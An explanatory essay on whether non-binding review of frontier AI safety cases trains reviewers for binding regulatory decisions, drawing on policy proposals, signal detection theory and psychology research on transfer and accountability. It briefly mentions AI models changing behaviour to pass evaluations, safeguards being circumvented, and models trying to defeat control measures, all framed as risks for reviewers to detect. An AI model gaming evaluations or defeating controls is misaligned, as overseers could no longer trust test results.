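# Whether AI safety review without legal consequences prepares reviewers for binding decisions

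## What advisory review is and what reviewer skill means

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. Governments, companies and researchers increasingly want outside experts to examine these models before release for serious dangers, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. An advisory review assesses a product or a safety argument, but its result has no legal effect on whether anyone may use the product. A binding review ends in a decision with legal force, such as an approval, a refusal or an order. In *United States*, a late 2026 guide to the new rules, the lawyer Jonathan Tam noted that most federal safeguards for frontier AI in the country are still voluntary and that bills in Congress that would require evaluation before release have yet to become law.

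Several proposals start with advisory review and make it binding once the process has been shown to work. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, suggested in July 2026 that developers voluntarily share models with a new standards body up to 30 days before release. Passing the review would become a condition of entering the US market once the body's protocol had proved "effective and robust". Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) argue in *Safety cases for frontier AI* that practice at reviewing builds the capacity to review, so a provisional body could begin by giving feedback and take on decision-making powers later. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, instead favours a federal agency that could block releases from its first day, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

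The staged plans are based on the assumption that the first phase trains people for the second. That requires transfer, which means applying what was learned in one setting to work in another. The practical question is whether reviewers who learned the work when their conclusions had no legal consequences can do it when a developer's product depends on those conclusions.

### What a safety case contains

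Much of the discussion concerns safety cases. In a safety case, a developer uses evidence and step-by-step reasoning to show that its system is safe enough for a stated use. Safety cases emerged in energy, petrochemicals and transport after accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, when critics came to doubt that following fixed design rules made developers think hard enough about safety. A reviewer starts by assuming that the system is unsafe, and the developer has to argue otherwise.

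Buhl and colleagues break a safety case into four components and sketch each for a hypothetical AI assistant. The scope sets the conditions under which the argument holds. In the sketch, anyone with a free account can use the model. The case allows for one year of expected improvement in prompting and in the software around the model, after which the developer must write a new case. The objective defines "safe enough", here as a chance of less than one in ten million per year that the model causes an event that kills 1,000 people or more. The argument, which connects the objective to the evidence, is that the model cannot cause such an event because it lacks certain dangerous capabilities. The evidence includes test results, reports from outsiders who attacked the model, and expert opinion on where the capability limits should lie.

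A reviewer can check something in each of these. They can ask whether one year of improvement is a realistic allowance, and whether the one-in-ten-million figure follows if the model stays under the capability limits. That inference looks much weaker than the test results it relies on. They can also ask whether the tests drew out everything the model can do, and rerun a few to see whether the results come out the same.

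Critics of safety cases think they give false assurance because adequate ones are so hard to write and review. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, though most practitioners believe in them. They also report that a capable review body has been essential in other industries, because without one, errors and confirmation bias can seriously distort the result.

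It also matters who acts on the reviewer's conclusion. Typically a developer writes the case, a reviewer assesses it, and someone else, such as a company board or a regulator, makes the decision. Sometimes a regulator both reviews the case and decides, so the reviewer's judgement takes effect directly or almost directly.

### Three forms of advisory review

In a practice review of a safety case, reviewers work through the developer's argument much as they would for a licence, but send back only comments. Buhl and colleagues suggest that, as an interim measure, a regulator could require companies to submit safety cases without having the power to penalise them or restrict a release. This would let regulators gain experience. Binding review already exists for nuclear power, petrochemical installations and railways, where a regulator must approve the safety case before granting a licence to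 build or operate.

In advisory testing, reviewers test the model directly. For example, they give it hacking tasks or try to break its safeguards, then report what they find. They don't have to judge whether the developer's whole argument for safety holds, and there may be no such argument to read. The binding counterpart is a test that a model must pass before it can go on sale, as in the later phase of Hassabis's plan.

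Review can be advisory even when testing is compulsory. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a blueprint for federal law, would require the most capable models to undergo evaluation by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing centre in the US Department of Commerce, once CAISI had the expertise and capacity. But CAISI would only recommend mitigations. The developer would still decide whether to release the model, and would have to publish the findings and its response to them. Having to publish may well put pressure on the company, but the review is still advisory because no CAISI finding would stop a release.

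Outside reading of a voluntarily published risk report requires the least from the developer. An academic or a non-profit group reads what the company has chosen to publish and points out weaknesses. The reader usually cannot rerun the tests, may be looking at a redacted text, and has no right to an answer. In a binding version, a government examiner would read the same sort of document and reach a legally enforceable verdict. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) proposes something close to this in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026). Under its plan, every large developer's published safety framework, which is its standing policy for managing risk, would have to meet a federal minimum. Government examiners would check compliance from the outset, and only the government would impose penalties.

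These activities give people different practice. Someone who has spent two years running hacking tests may never have had to judge whether a complete safety case is good enough. A careful reader of published reports may never have worked with an unreleased model. Evidence that one of these activities prepares reviewers for binding work does not show whether the others do.

### The parts of reviewer skill

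Reviewer skill is the ability to find important faults, judge whether the evidence is sufficient, decide in time, and defend the decision. A reviewer can be good at one of these and poor at another, so it helps to consider them separately.

Technical analysis means understanding how the evidence came about and how it could mislead. For instance, a reviewer of an AI safety case needs to know that a model might change its behaviour to pass an evaluation, and what traces that could leave in the results. This part of the job differs least between advisory and binding review, because a badly designed test has the same flaw whether or not the review is binding.

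Every safety case has gaps. Judging sufficiency means deciding, after the analysis, whether the remaining gaps are small enough to accept. ARI distinguishes compliance from adequacy. If a developer promised to test its model for knowledge of biological weapons before release, an examiner can check compliance by comparing the developer's records with the promise. Whether the policy was enough is a question of adequacy, and ARI would never let the government delegate that question, even if accredited private firms one day took over much of the compliance work. Adequacy is especially hard to judge for frontier AI because there is no agreed standard. Buhl and colleagues expect experts to disagree about it, and to disagree more as systems advance. An advisory reviewer can list concerns and leave the reader to weigh them, but a binding reviewer has to decide whether the safety case is sufficient.

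Reviewers also need to manage their time and their requests for information, a more routine skill that proposals discuss less. A reviewer with 30 days has to request enough data to avoid guessing, but not so much that the answers arrive after the deadline. The consequences of missing a deadline depend on the rules. Under OpenAI's plan, a developer could release its model without penalty if CAISI ran out of time, even because of a shortage of staff or hardware, so a slow reviewer would have no say before launch. Where a product needs a licence, reviewers are instead under pressure because delay keeps it off the market. Advisory reviewers often work with whatever the developer agrees to hand over, whereas reviewers at a body with legal powers can demand documents and have to know which ones to demand.

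The last part is defending a contested decision, meaning one that the affected party can and does oppose with evidence, argument or appeal. Under ARI's plan, for example, senior officials could order an emergency halt to a dangerous release, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government petitioned a court to extend it. The court would want substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm, and the developer could appeal. A reviewer whose analysis supported such an order would need complete records, written reasons that hold up under hostile reading, and answers for the developer's own experts, who probably know the system better. A developer that disagrees with an advisory review can go ahead without challenging it.

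### Skilled people and capable organisations

All of these abilities belong to individual reviewers, whereas staff numbers, templates and records of past reviews belong to the organisation and can improve even if the reviewers do not. An agency that writes a good checklist during its trial phase will probably produce faster and more consistent reviews afterwards, even if it has replaced half its staff. The trial phase would have been useful, but the improvement would not show that any reviewer had become more skilled.

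Able reviewers are also of limited use in a body that is too small for its task. Third Way, an American think tank, argues for mandatory vetting in *Check Before Launch*, which puts CAISI's budget at $15 million and calls this too little to assess models systematically. ARI similarly distinguishes expertise from capacity, predicting that the government could sustain deep expertise but would probably fall behind on the volume of examinations. Its remedy is also meant to maintain federal examiners' skills, as they would always carry out a share of the examinations themselves to keep pace with the technology.

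The staged plans are vaguer about individual reviewers. Hassabis would move to binding review once the protocol has proved effective, and OpenAI would make evaluation compulsory once CAISI has enough expertise and capacity. Neither plan includes a way to check that the reviewers are competent. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, raised this issue when Australia's government announced plans for an AI safety regulator with powers to penalise companies. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* quotes the society's chief executive, Prins Ralson, asking about the people who would do the work: "How will we know they have the capability to do the job?"

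### Discrimination and threshold

Counting objections alone is not enough to tell whether reviewers' skill has changed. If a body moves from advisory to binding review and its reviewers begin to object half as often, they may have become worse at spotting faults or less willing to object. Signal detection theory, a branch of psychology and statistics that studies yes-or-no judgements under uncertainty, offers a way to distinguish between the two.

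The theory separates a reviewer's discrimination from their threshold. Discrimination is how well the reviewer tells defective submissions from sound ones, regardless of where the threshold is set. The threshold is how much doubt the reviewer needs before objecting. Two reviewers with equal discrimination can object at very different rates because one needs less doubt to object.

In an invented example, a reviewer sees 100 safety cases in a practice phase, 20 defective and 80 sound, and later another 100 with the same mix in binding review. Flagging a defective case is a hit, and flagging a sound one is a false alarm.

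| Invented figures | Hits (of 20 defective) | False alarms (of 80 sound) | Discrimination, d' | Threshold, c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practice review | 16 | 24 | 1.37 | −0.16 |
| Binding review | 12 | 8 | 1.53 | 0.51 |

The last two columns come from these formulas, in which hits and false alarms enter as proportions:

d' = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

c = −½[z(hits) + z(false alarms)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. Half the curve lies below its centre, so z(0.5) is 0, and larger proportions give positive values. In the practice phase, the hit rate is 16/20 = 0.8 and the false-alarm rate is 24/80 = 0.3, which give z-values of 0.842 and −0.524. The difference between them is d', which is 1.37, and minus half their sum is c, which is −0.16. In the theory, each safety case raises some doubt in the reviewer, and defective cases raise more on average.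 d' is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations, so a reviewer who cannot tell the cases apart has a d' of 0. c is negative for a reviewer who objects readily and positive for one who needs a lot of doubt before objecting.

Objections have fallen from 40 to 20, but discrimination (d') has risen only slightly. With only 20 defective cases in each batch, the standard error on each d' is about 0.35, so the rise could easily be chance. The shift in c is nearly three times its standard error, so it is much less likely to be chance. This reviewer detects faults about as well as before but has become more reluctant to object.

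If the reviewer in the binding phase catches the same 12 defective cases but still flags 24 sound ones, d' drops to 0.78. This is a real loss of discrimination, although the total number of objections falls only from 40 to 36. A reviewer can object less often without losing skill, or lose much of that skill while the number of objections barely changes.

A higher threshold can still do harm. In the original example, eight defective cases get through in binding review, compared with four in practice review, while the reviewer makes 16 fewer needless objections. That trade is worthwhile only if missing a defect is less than four times as bad as objecting to a sound case. For systems that might cause a catastrophe, most people would consider a missed defect far more than four times as bad. Choosing the threshold well is part of judging sufficiency, so a reviewer can keep a steady d' and still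 do the job worse. An agency can move a threshold with clearer instructions or a different burden of proof, whereas poor discrimination calls for training, better evidence or other reviewers.

Real figures of this kind are hard to get because someone has to know which submissions were defective. If a regulator refuses a product, it may never go into use, and no one would learn whether the refusal was right. Developers may also submit stronger safety cases once a refusal can hurt them, in which case objections would fall even if the reviewer had not changed. The d' score covers only the yes-or-no judgement, so a reviewer with an excellent score might still miss deadlines or lose appeals.

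## The argument that practice without consequences does not prepare reviewers

Sceptics of the staged plans can argue that the first phase trains people for the wrong job. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Stakes, deadlines and opposition make reviewers careful and decisive.
2. Advisory review lacks them.
3. Skill that people form without them does not carry over to work that has them.
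4. So advisory review leaves a regulator unprepared for binding decisions.

This version combines claims that several writers make for other purposes, and none of them makes the whole argument. Third Way comes close to the second premise when it objects that developers can withdraw from a voluntary review at any time. It also complains that two US bills, the FRONTIER Act and the Great American AI Act, never require anyone to decide before release whether to block a model. But Third Way is concerned with public safety and even-handed treatment of developers, and it does not discuss what reviewers learn. The other premises draw mostly on the psychology of training and expertise.

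*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, offers some support for the first premise. It observes that weather forecasters, engineers and logistics specialists usually resist judging matters outside their competence. Kahneman and Klein suspect that the personal risks of overconfidence are part of the reason. But these professions also have standard methods and clear feedback, so the observation doesn't isolate the effect of consequences. Court judges are a difficult case for the sceptic. They rule between opposing lawyers, often with a great deal at stake, and higher courts can overturn them. Yet in a 1992 review of the evidence, the psychologist James Shanteau put them among the occupations in which experienced people performed poorly, along with stockbrokers and college admissions officers, while livestock judges and grain inspectors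 were among those who did well.

The second premise is true of legal consequences by definition, but advisory reviewers can still face other consequences. In June 2026 the US government effectively suspended access to Anthropic's model Fable 5 after another company found a way around its safeguards. An evaluator whose advisory report had missed such a flaw would have had to explain why. An advisory body can also set itself deadlines and invite opposition.

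In support of the third premise, a sceptic can point to the many ways training differs from work. *Transfer*, a 1994 National Academies review of research on training, lists stress, motivation, social relations and the unwritten rules of the job among the differences. It reports that new Los Angeles police officers were commonly told on the beat to forget everything they had learned at the academy. The psychologist Detterman (1993) went further and argued that people do not regularly transfer learning from one situation to another. That claim is too strong for the sceptic's argument, because if it were true, a regulator's binding decisions on this year's models would also do little to prepare it for next year's.

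The conclusion also does not define "unprepared". Psychologists often measure transfer as a saving, or how much faster people learn a second task because they have learned the first. In an invented example, new examiners need 20 binding reviews to become competent, and examiners with two years of advisory practice need 12. The saving is 8 out of 20, or 40 percent. If the practised examiners needed 24, the saving would be minus 20 percent, which psychologists call negative transfer.

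A sceptic can object to advisory practice even if it helps examiners a little. No reviewer can stop a dangerous model during the advisory phase, and a saving of 5 percent would not justify two years of that. So it matters how much carries over, and for which parts of the job. Transfer could even be negative, making examiners worse than newcomers, if, say, two years of writing suggestions made it harder for them to refuse anything.

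### Easy cases and early withdrawals

Reviewers may also practise on the wrong material. A developer with nothing at risk can send a summary instead of a full safety case, offer a model that nobody worries about, or withdraw when the questions get awkward. Compulsory submission without penalties, which Buhl and colleagues suggest as an interim measure, would make it harder to withdraw. It would do less to improve the quality of submissions, since the developer would still face no penalty for a thin safety case.

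Suppose developers have 20 safety cases, six of which contain a serious flaw. They hold back three of the flawed cases and withdraw two more once reviewers start asking questions. The reviewers complete the remaining 15 reviews, only one of which should end in an objection, so they get almost no practice at objecting. They may also learn to expect sound submissions, which is a bad habit to bring to a binding phase in which six of 20 cases are flawed.

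The practice material may be unrepresentative not only because of developers' motives but also because the arguments in safety cases will change. Buhl and colleagues expect early safety cases to argue, as their own sketch does, that a model lacks dangerous capabilities. As models improve, this will stop being true, and developers will need other arguments. They might claim that control measures prevent the harm, that the model can be trusted not to cause it, or that other AI systems have verified its safety. There are no well-established methods yet for supporting these claims. A reviewer who spent the trial phase checking whether tests revealed everything a model could do would then have to judge whether safeguards hold against a model that may be trying to defeat them. But a regulator with binding powers from the first day would face the same change.

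Low stakes could even make some submissions more informative. A developer whose submission can't be rejected has less reason to hide a weak point or have lawyers go over every sentence. Its candor probably depends on whether it wants advice or good publicity.

A review body can also make up for a run of easy cases. According to the National Academies, varied practice generally improves later performance, though it tends to slow learning at first. They also say that people never learn to recognise when a procedure applies if their training always makes it obvious which one to use. A body that receives mostly sound safety cases could write some flawed ones and mix them in without telling the reviewers which they are.

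### What low stakes allow

Defenders of advisory review can reply that people need somewhere to make mistakes. The National Academies make a similar point about learning on the job, since nobody would put a novice straight into a cockpit as copilot. In advisory review, an examiner can object to a sound safety case, find out why the objection was wrong, and try again without keeping a product off the market. Two teams can also review the same case separately and compare conclusions. A regulator making binding decisions would find this much harder, because a developer whose product it refused would want to show the court the more favourable report.

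Low stakes also make it easier for reviewers to disagree with their own agency. Kahneman and Klein note that organisations typically suppress doubts gradually as they commit to a major plan. Klein's remedy is the "premortem", in which a team imagines that its plan has ended in disaster and everyone takes two minutes to write down why. Reviewers could do the same with a safety case, and they will probably speak more freely before the agency has a legal position to protect.

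Even poor early safety cases can teach developers and reviewers something. Buhl and colleagues expect the first ones to be somewhat experimental, and think writing them will probably be essential to developing good methods. They advise decision-makers not to rely on safety cases until the methods are more robust, and suggest that regulators may want to wait until they can give developers clearer expectations. A regulator that made binding decisions before then would be enforcing a standard that hardly anyone understood. In an advisory phase, the developer can fix a weak argument and resubmit it, and the reviewers can see which of their comments helped.

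Advisory review can also include opposing arguments. Buhl and colleagues suggest that a third party could write a "risk case" arguing against the developer's safety case, so that the regulator reads both. They propose this to guard against confirmation bias, but it would also give reviewers practice at weighing the two sides. Advisory work can continue after review becomes binding. Nuclear regulators, for example, commonly comment on early drafts of the safety cases they will later rule on.

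This reply describes what advisory review makes possible, but an actual trial phase may include little of it. An understaffed body might look at each submission once, send its comments and never follow up, and reviewers learn from a mistake only if someone discovers it.

### How similar practice and work must be

Psychologists have argued for more than a century about when learning carries over from one task to another. In 1901 Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth proposed that transfer depends on how many identical elements the two tasks share. They rejected the older view that studying subjects such as Latin or geometry strengthens the mind for everything else. On their theory, an examiner gains little from general experience of reviewing and is helped instead by having already done the particular things the new job requires.

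The theory becomes circular if researchers wait until they observe transfer to decide which elements the tasks must have shared. Singley and Anderson avoided this in a study of three text editors, described by the National Academies. They wrote 107 rules that could reproduce editing in all three programs, noted which rules the programs shared, and predicted how much learning one program would help with another. The results strongly supported the predictions. In a fair test of advisory review, researchers would also specify the shared elements before looking at how the reviewers performed.

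Some of the failures to transfer look relevant to reviewers. People trained to recognise correct flight paths got better at recognising them but not at producing them. Practice at evaluating computer code didn't help people write it, or the other way round. A reviewer who is good at spotting flaws might therefore still be poor at writing a refusal that survives an appeal.

Two other experiments suggest that the value of practice depends on what people learn from it. In one, people did arithmetic with letters of the alphabet for 12 sessions of nearly 500 problems each. The extra time they needed for each additional step of counting fell from 486 milliseconds to 45. When the experimenters switched to new letters, it rose almost to where it had started, apparently because people had memorised answers. In the other, schoolchildren threw darts at an underwater target, some of them after hearing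 an explanation of how water bends light. With the target 12 inches deep, both groups did about equally well. When the depth changed to 4 inches, the children who had heard the explanation soon corrected their aim, while the others kept missing badly. So reviewers who learn why a kind of test misleads should cope better with a new model than reviewers who only remember which of last year's tests were faulty.

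Psychologists distinguish near transfer, between very similar tasks, from far transfer, between dissimilar ones. The National Research Council's *How People Learn* (2000) gives applying school subjects outside school as an example of far transfer. Barnett and Ceci, in *When and where do we apply what we learn* (2002), argue that the debate over far transfer has made little progress because researchers compare studies that differ in too many ways. They list nine dimensions on which learning and its later use can differ. Three concern what people carry over, such as the kind of skill, and six concern the context: the field of knowledge, the place, the time that has passed, the purpose, the social setting, and the mode, such as speech or writing. The education writer Didau gives the example of students who can use what they learned in a history lesson in the exam hall but can't apply their skill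 with historical sources to a literary text.

Moving from advisory to binding review changes little on some of these dimensions and a lot on others. The field of knowledge stays the same, and the reviewers may work in the same offices. The purpose changes from helping a developer improve its argument to deciding whether it may sell its product. The social setting changes too, since a developer that used to answer questions willingly may now respond through lawyers. Reviewers who have only written comments may have to give spoken evidence. The time between advisory and binding review could range from weeks to years, depending on how long the legislation takes.

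Consequences may also affect what people think the practice is for. According to a US National Science Foundation report on transfer of learning, learners' expectations about the purpose of the original learning are one of the things that can influence whether they use it later. Reviewers who believe that nobody will act on their comments may prepare differently from reviewers who expect to make the same judgement with legal force next year. That difference would be an effect of stakes, but an agency could produce some of it just by telling reviewers what the practice is for.

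### Feedback and expertise

Practice that resembles the real task is not enough if people learn nothing from it. Ericsson, Krampe and Tesch-Römer (1993), in *The Role of Deliberate Practice in the Acquisition of Expert Performance*, attribute expert performance to prolonged effort at activities designed to improve it. *Confirmation of the importance of deliberate practice in the development of excellence* (2020), a summary of this research, lists immediate feedback and frequent repetition of the same task as features of such practice. In the original research, top violinists in Berlin had done more deliberate practice than less skilled ones. This comparison can't rule out that gifted players are more willing to practise, and psychologists still dispute how much of the difference practice explains.

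Ericsson later wrote that doing routine work proficiently may bring no further improvement, and that people improve by deliberately trying to change particular aspects of what they do. A regulator could therefore make binding decisions for years and stop getting better. An advisory body that treats its reviews as routine could stop improving too, and its reviewers may have less motivation than a regulator's to make the effort.

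Kahneman and Klein set two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The environment must contain cues that are reliably related to what happens later, and the expert must have had an adequate opportunity to learn those cues through long practice with feedback that is "both rapid and unequivocal". Nurses in neonatal intensive care can meet both conditions. Some could tell that an infant was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests came back positive, and they soon found out whether they were right. Experts who make long-term political forecasts meet neither condition, and those in a study by Philip Tetlock did no better than untrained newspaper readers.

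Experts can meet the two conditions in one part of their job and fail them in another. Auditors, for instance, may be skilled with hard data such as unpaid invoices but much worse at noticing signs of fraud. The same could easily happen to AI safety reviewers. They can rerun a test and learn within days whether the reported score was right, but may wait years to learn whether the score was good enough evidence of safety. The two conditions apply to intuition, and a safety review is mostly slow, deliberate analysis. But there may be no calculation that settles whether the remaining gaps are acceptable, so the final decision probably relies heavily on intuition.

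A reviewer's confidence doesn't show whether their judgments are accurate. Kahneman once assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. Statistics from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value, yet he went on feeling sure about each candidate. Reviewers may therefore learn less from an annual report on their agency's accuracy than from being told, case by case, what they missed.

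In all these theories, the main variables are feedback and the similarity of practice to the job. Stakes can make practice feel more like the real decision, and they give developers a reason to argue back, which can expose mistakes. They can also make people work harder. But an agency can supply some of this without legal consequences, for example through timed exercises with planted flaws and an opposing team. And if reviewers never find out whether they were right, higher stakes may make them more anxious without making them more accurate. Experiments on accountability can show whether expecting to have to justify a judgement has an effect of its own.

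Binding review can itself provide very poor feedback, because a refused product may never go into use. It then causes no harm, so the refusal looks wise whether the product was dangerous or safe. Mistaken approvals are more likely to come to light, so a regulator that learns only from visible errors may become steadily more reluctant to approve anything. Kahneman and Klein use the term "wicked" for environments that teach people the wrong lessons. Their example is an early 20th-century physician who often sensed which patients were about to develop typhoid and checked by feeling their tongues. He didn't wash his hands between patients, so his examinations infected them and made his predictions come true.

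Advisory review has an advantage over binding review because a developer can release a model despite an objection, and events can then test the objection. If a reviewer warns that outsiders will break the safeguards and someone does so within a week, the feedback is fast and clear. Reviewers learn much less about the risk of rare catastrophes. Suppose a reviewer puts the risk of a catastrophe at 1 percent a year, while the developer puts it at one in ten million. A year without a catastrophe is 99 percent likely if the reviewer is right and almost certain if the developer is, so it shifts the odds between the two views by only about 1 percent. Neither advisory nor binding review will provide much feedback on the judgements that matter most, unless reviewers also practise on cases with known answers.

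### What each side predicts

The clearest test would compare the first binding reviews of people who have practised advisory review with those of equally qualified people who have not. Sceptics and defenders of advisory review should make different predictions about each part of reviewer skill.

| Part of the skill | If the sceptic is right, practised reviewers will | If the defender is right, practised reviewers will |
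|---|---|---|
| Technical analysis | find few more real faults than newcomers | find clearly more from the first case |
| Judging sufficiency | put off verdicts, or change their threshold sharply once a refusal has legal force | tell sound cases from defective ones better, with a steady threshold, if they practised giving verdicts and learned the outcomes |
| Managing time and requests | miss deadlines and ask for the wrong documents about as often as newcomers | work faster and make fewer needless requests, if they practised against a deadline |
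| Defending a contested decision | lose appeals over the same gaps in records and reasons as newcomers | leave fewer such gaps, if someone argued the developer's side in practice |

The defender's predictions mostly come with conditions, so if a trial phase produced poor reviewers, a defender could always excuse the result by saying that the trial hadn't included the right kind of practice. To be fair to both sides, one has to establish what the trial phase included before looking at how its reviewers did later.

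The theories support different sides for different skills. Technical analysis should carry over best, because it shares the most elements with binding work and can provide quick feedback. If it didn't, the defender's case would be seriously weakened. Defending a contested decision shares the fewest elements with ordinary advisory review, so the theories support the sceptic on that skill unless the practice included real argument. Judging sufficiency and managing time should depend heavily on how the agency ran the trial phase. An advisory body that never had to reach a verdict by a fixed date would have given its reviewers little practice at either.

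Two further comparisons would separate the effects of stakes and feedback. One would add consequences to a review task while keeping the cases and feedback the same. Better discrimination would directly support the first premise, but a change in threshold alone would not show greater skill. The other would add quick feedback without consequences. A large and lasting improvement would mean that reviewers can learn much of the job before they have the power to refuse.

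## Experiments on judgement with and without real consequences

The sceptic's first premise is that stakes, deadlines and opposition make reviewers careful and decisive. The evidence on deadlines comes mostly from reviewers at work, but psychologists have studied stakes and opposition in experiments. These experiments often vary accountability, the expectation of having to justify a judgement to someone else. *Lessons from five decades of experimental and behavioral research on accountability*, a systematic review, covers 266 experiments published between 1970 and 2016. Accountability is only part of what changes when review becomes binding, but an advisory body could create it too, so it matters which forms of it work, if any.

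### Having to justify a judgement

Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed research on when accountability reduces bias, has no effect or makes bias worse. It helps only under narrow conditions, which Philip Tetlock, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania, described in an interview with the journalist Julie Beck, in *The Tricky Psychology of Holding Government Accountable*. People need to expect, before they decide, that they will answer to an audience they respect and whose views they don't know, and they must feel no pressure to defend what they have already said or done. Tetlock said that most other forms of accountability do not improve judgement.

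People tend to give too much weight to the evidence they see first. In 1983, Tetlock ran an experiment using the evidence in a murder trial. *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability* (Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger, 1989) recounts that participants who expected to justify their views paid more attention to all the evidence and revised their first impressions more readily when later evidence contradicted them. That would be valuable in a safety reviewer, who usually reads the developer's argument first.

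The 1989 paper reports a larger experiment, in which 325 people gave their views on affirmative action quotas, university tuition fees, a freeze on nuclear weapons and capital punishment. Some answered anonymously. Others expected to explain and justify their opinions to another participant in a recorded conversation. Some of this second group knew that the other participant was consistently liberal, some knew that the participant was consistently conservative, and the rest knew nothing about the participant's opinions. Half of all the people in the experiment wrote down their thoughts before rating the policies, and the other half rated the policies first.

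Two coders scored the written thoughts for complexity on a scale from 1 to 7. Someone who wrote only that capital punishment is barbaric scored 1. Someone who felt that some crimes deserve the death penalty but worried about executing the innocent scored 3. Higher scores required the writer to connect the competing considerations, for example by saying when one should outweigh the other.

| Person the participant expected to face | Complexity of thoughts written before taking a position | Complexity of thoughts written afterwards |
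|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1.56 | 1.64 |
| Someone with unknown views | 2.05 | 1.39 |
| A liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 |
| A conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 |

People's thinking was most complex when they had not yet taken a position and did not know what their listener believed. Apparently they tried to anticipate objections from any direction. If they knew the listener's politics, they tended to conform. On a seven-point scale where higher numbers are more liberal, the average rating was 4.8 among people who didn't expect to face anyone, about 5.5 among those expecting a liberal and about 4.4 among those expecting a conservative. They conformed only when they had written down their thoughts before giving the ratings. People who had already committed themselves looked for reasons why they were right, which Tetlock and his co-authors call bolstering. Their thinking was simpler than that of people who didn't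 have to justify anything.

So the order of events in a review matters. An examiner who knows from the start that a panel with unknown opinions will question the verdict is in the same position as the people who thought hardest in the experiments. If the examiner has already told the developer in writing that its safety case is inadequate, the same panel will probably encourage bolstering. An appeal comes after the decision, when the agency has a position to defend, but expecting one can still help if it makes reviewers look for objections before they decide.

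More complex reasoning is not necessarily more accurate, and capital punishment has no agreed right answer to check participants' views against. The effect was also modest in absolute terms. Even the most thoughtful group averaged about 2, so most of its members did not fully set out two sides of an issue. The murder-trial experiment is closer to a reviewer's work because participants had to weigh evidence about a particular case.

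### Accountability without legal force

The prospect of a recorded conversation with a stranger was enough to produce these effects, even though nobody could fine the participants or overturn their opinions. Evidence that accountability improves judgement therefore doesn't show that reviewers need legal powers. An advisory body could tell its reviewers at the outset that they will have to defend their conclusions to outside experts, without telling them what those experts think.

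Accountable Governance, a research project at Utrecht University, describes an experiment in which professional regulators and students judged a case with conflicting and incomplete information. The results suggest that accountability can improve regulators' decision time and recall of the facts, and keep them from giving too much weight to the latest information. Researchers in this field generally treat a longer decision time as a sign of effort, but it may be less welcome at an agency with 30 days to finish a review.

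Schillemans and Aleksovska studied accountability without punishment among administrative leaders in Denmark. They varied several features of hypothetical situations and compared the officials' decisions. A combination of external incentives and the officials' relationship with the body they answered to best explained the results. If that holds for AI evaluators, they may take an advisory panel seriously because they value its opinion of them, even though it cannot punish them.

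Professional loyalties can make accountability less useful. In *Do the Right Thing*, an experiment at several advertising agencies, staff predicted how much consumers would like each of 12 advertisements, using their own impressions and some research data. When they expected to justify their predictions, account and research staff relied more on the data, while creative staff relied on it less. Each group moved towards the way of judging its own department preferred. Accountability also made people more confident, whether or not their predictions were accurate. A review team of engineers and lawyers might similarly find it harder to agree once each member has to answer to their own profession.

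Binding review adds audiences whose views reviewers can often guess. The developer wants approval, the head of the agency may have taken a public position, and earlier court rulings show which kinds of reasons survive an appeal. Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014), in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, make a related criticism of laboratory research, where participants usually don't know which ways of reaching a decision their evaluators consider good, so they look for one that almost anyone would accept. Employees generally know which procedures their managers approve of, and may follow them even when the procedures are poor. An advisory body with a varied outside panel could therefore offer better conditions for careful thought than a regulator whose leaders have made their wishes known.

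These pressures may also change how readily reviewers object without making them better at telling safe systems from dangerous ones. In *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, Tetlock and Mellers make this point about intelligence analysts judging whether countries are secretly developing nuclear weapons. When the evidence is ambiguous, analysts will make some errors under any kind of pressure, and the pressure affects only whether they lean towards false alarms or missed threats. An AI review agency would probably object more often if it feared blame for a catastrophe and less often if it had just lost in court, and in either case its reviewers might feel that the stakes had made them more careful.

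Tetlock and Mellers also list experiments in which accountability made judgement worse. People became more easily distracted by information of little value, more committed to failing investments, and more averse to risk and ambiguity. Distraction is a particular danger with safety cases, because a developer can add hundreds of pages of test results that have little to do with the main argument. A reviewer who wants to show that they considered everything might give those pages too much weight.

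### Answering for the method or the result

An agency also has to decide whether to judge reviewers on how they reach a decision (process accountability) or on whether it turns out to be right (outcome accountability). According to Patil and colleagues, process accountability works better in most laboratory studies. It has led to better probability estimates and more thorough searches for information, and has made people less likely to keep investing in failures. Patil and colleagues suspect that part of the advantage comes from how experimenters treat participants. Participants judged on process usually get an interview about their reasoning, which may make them feel respected, while those judged on outcomes sometimes get only a bonus.

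Most of these experiments last a single session, but *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (Chang, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) followed forecasters for ten months. The main experiment had 1,850 participants, who could answer up to 137 questions about world politics, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile before June 2015. All received the same forecasting training. The experimenters then randomly assigned them to be held accountable for the quality of their reasoning, for their accuracy, or for both equally.

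The process score combined ratings of the forecasters' written reasons with habits that had correlated with accuracy in earlier years, such as updating forecasts often. Chang and colleagues measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the stated probabilities and what happened. On a yes-or-no question, a perfect forecast scores 0, a completely wrong one scores 2, and a forecast of 50 percent scores 0.5. When the researchers averaged the forecasts within each group, the outcome group scored 0.277, the mixed group 0.297 and the process group 0.330.

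Individual forecasters held accountable for outcomes and those held accountable for process were about equally accurate on questions early in the season, but the outcome group did better on later ones. This is some of the best evidence that a form of accountability can affect learning. It involved no legal consequences, since participants received scores and nobody could refuse a product or lose a court case.

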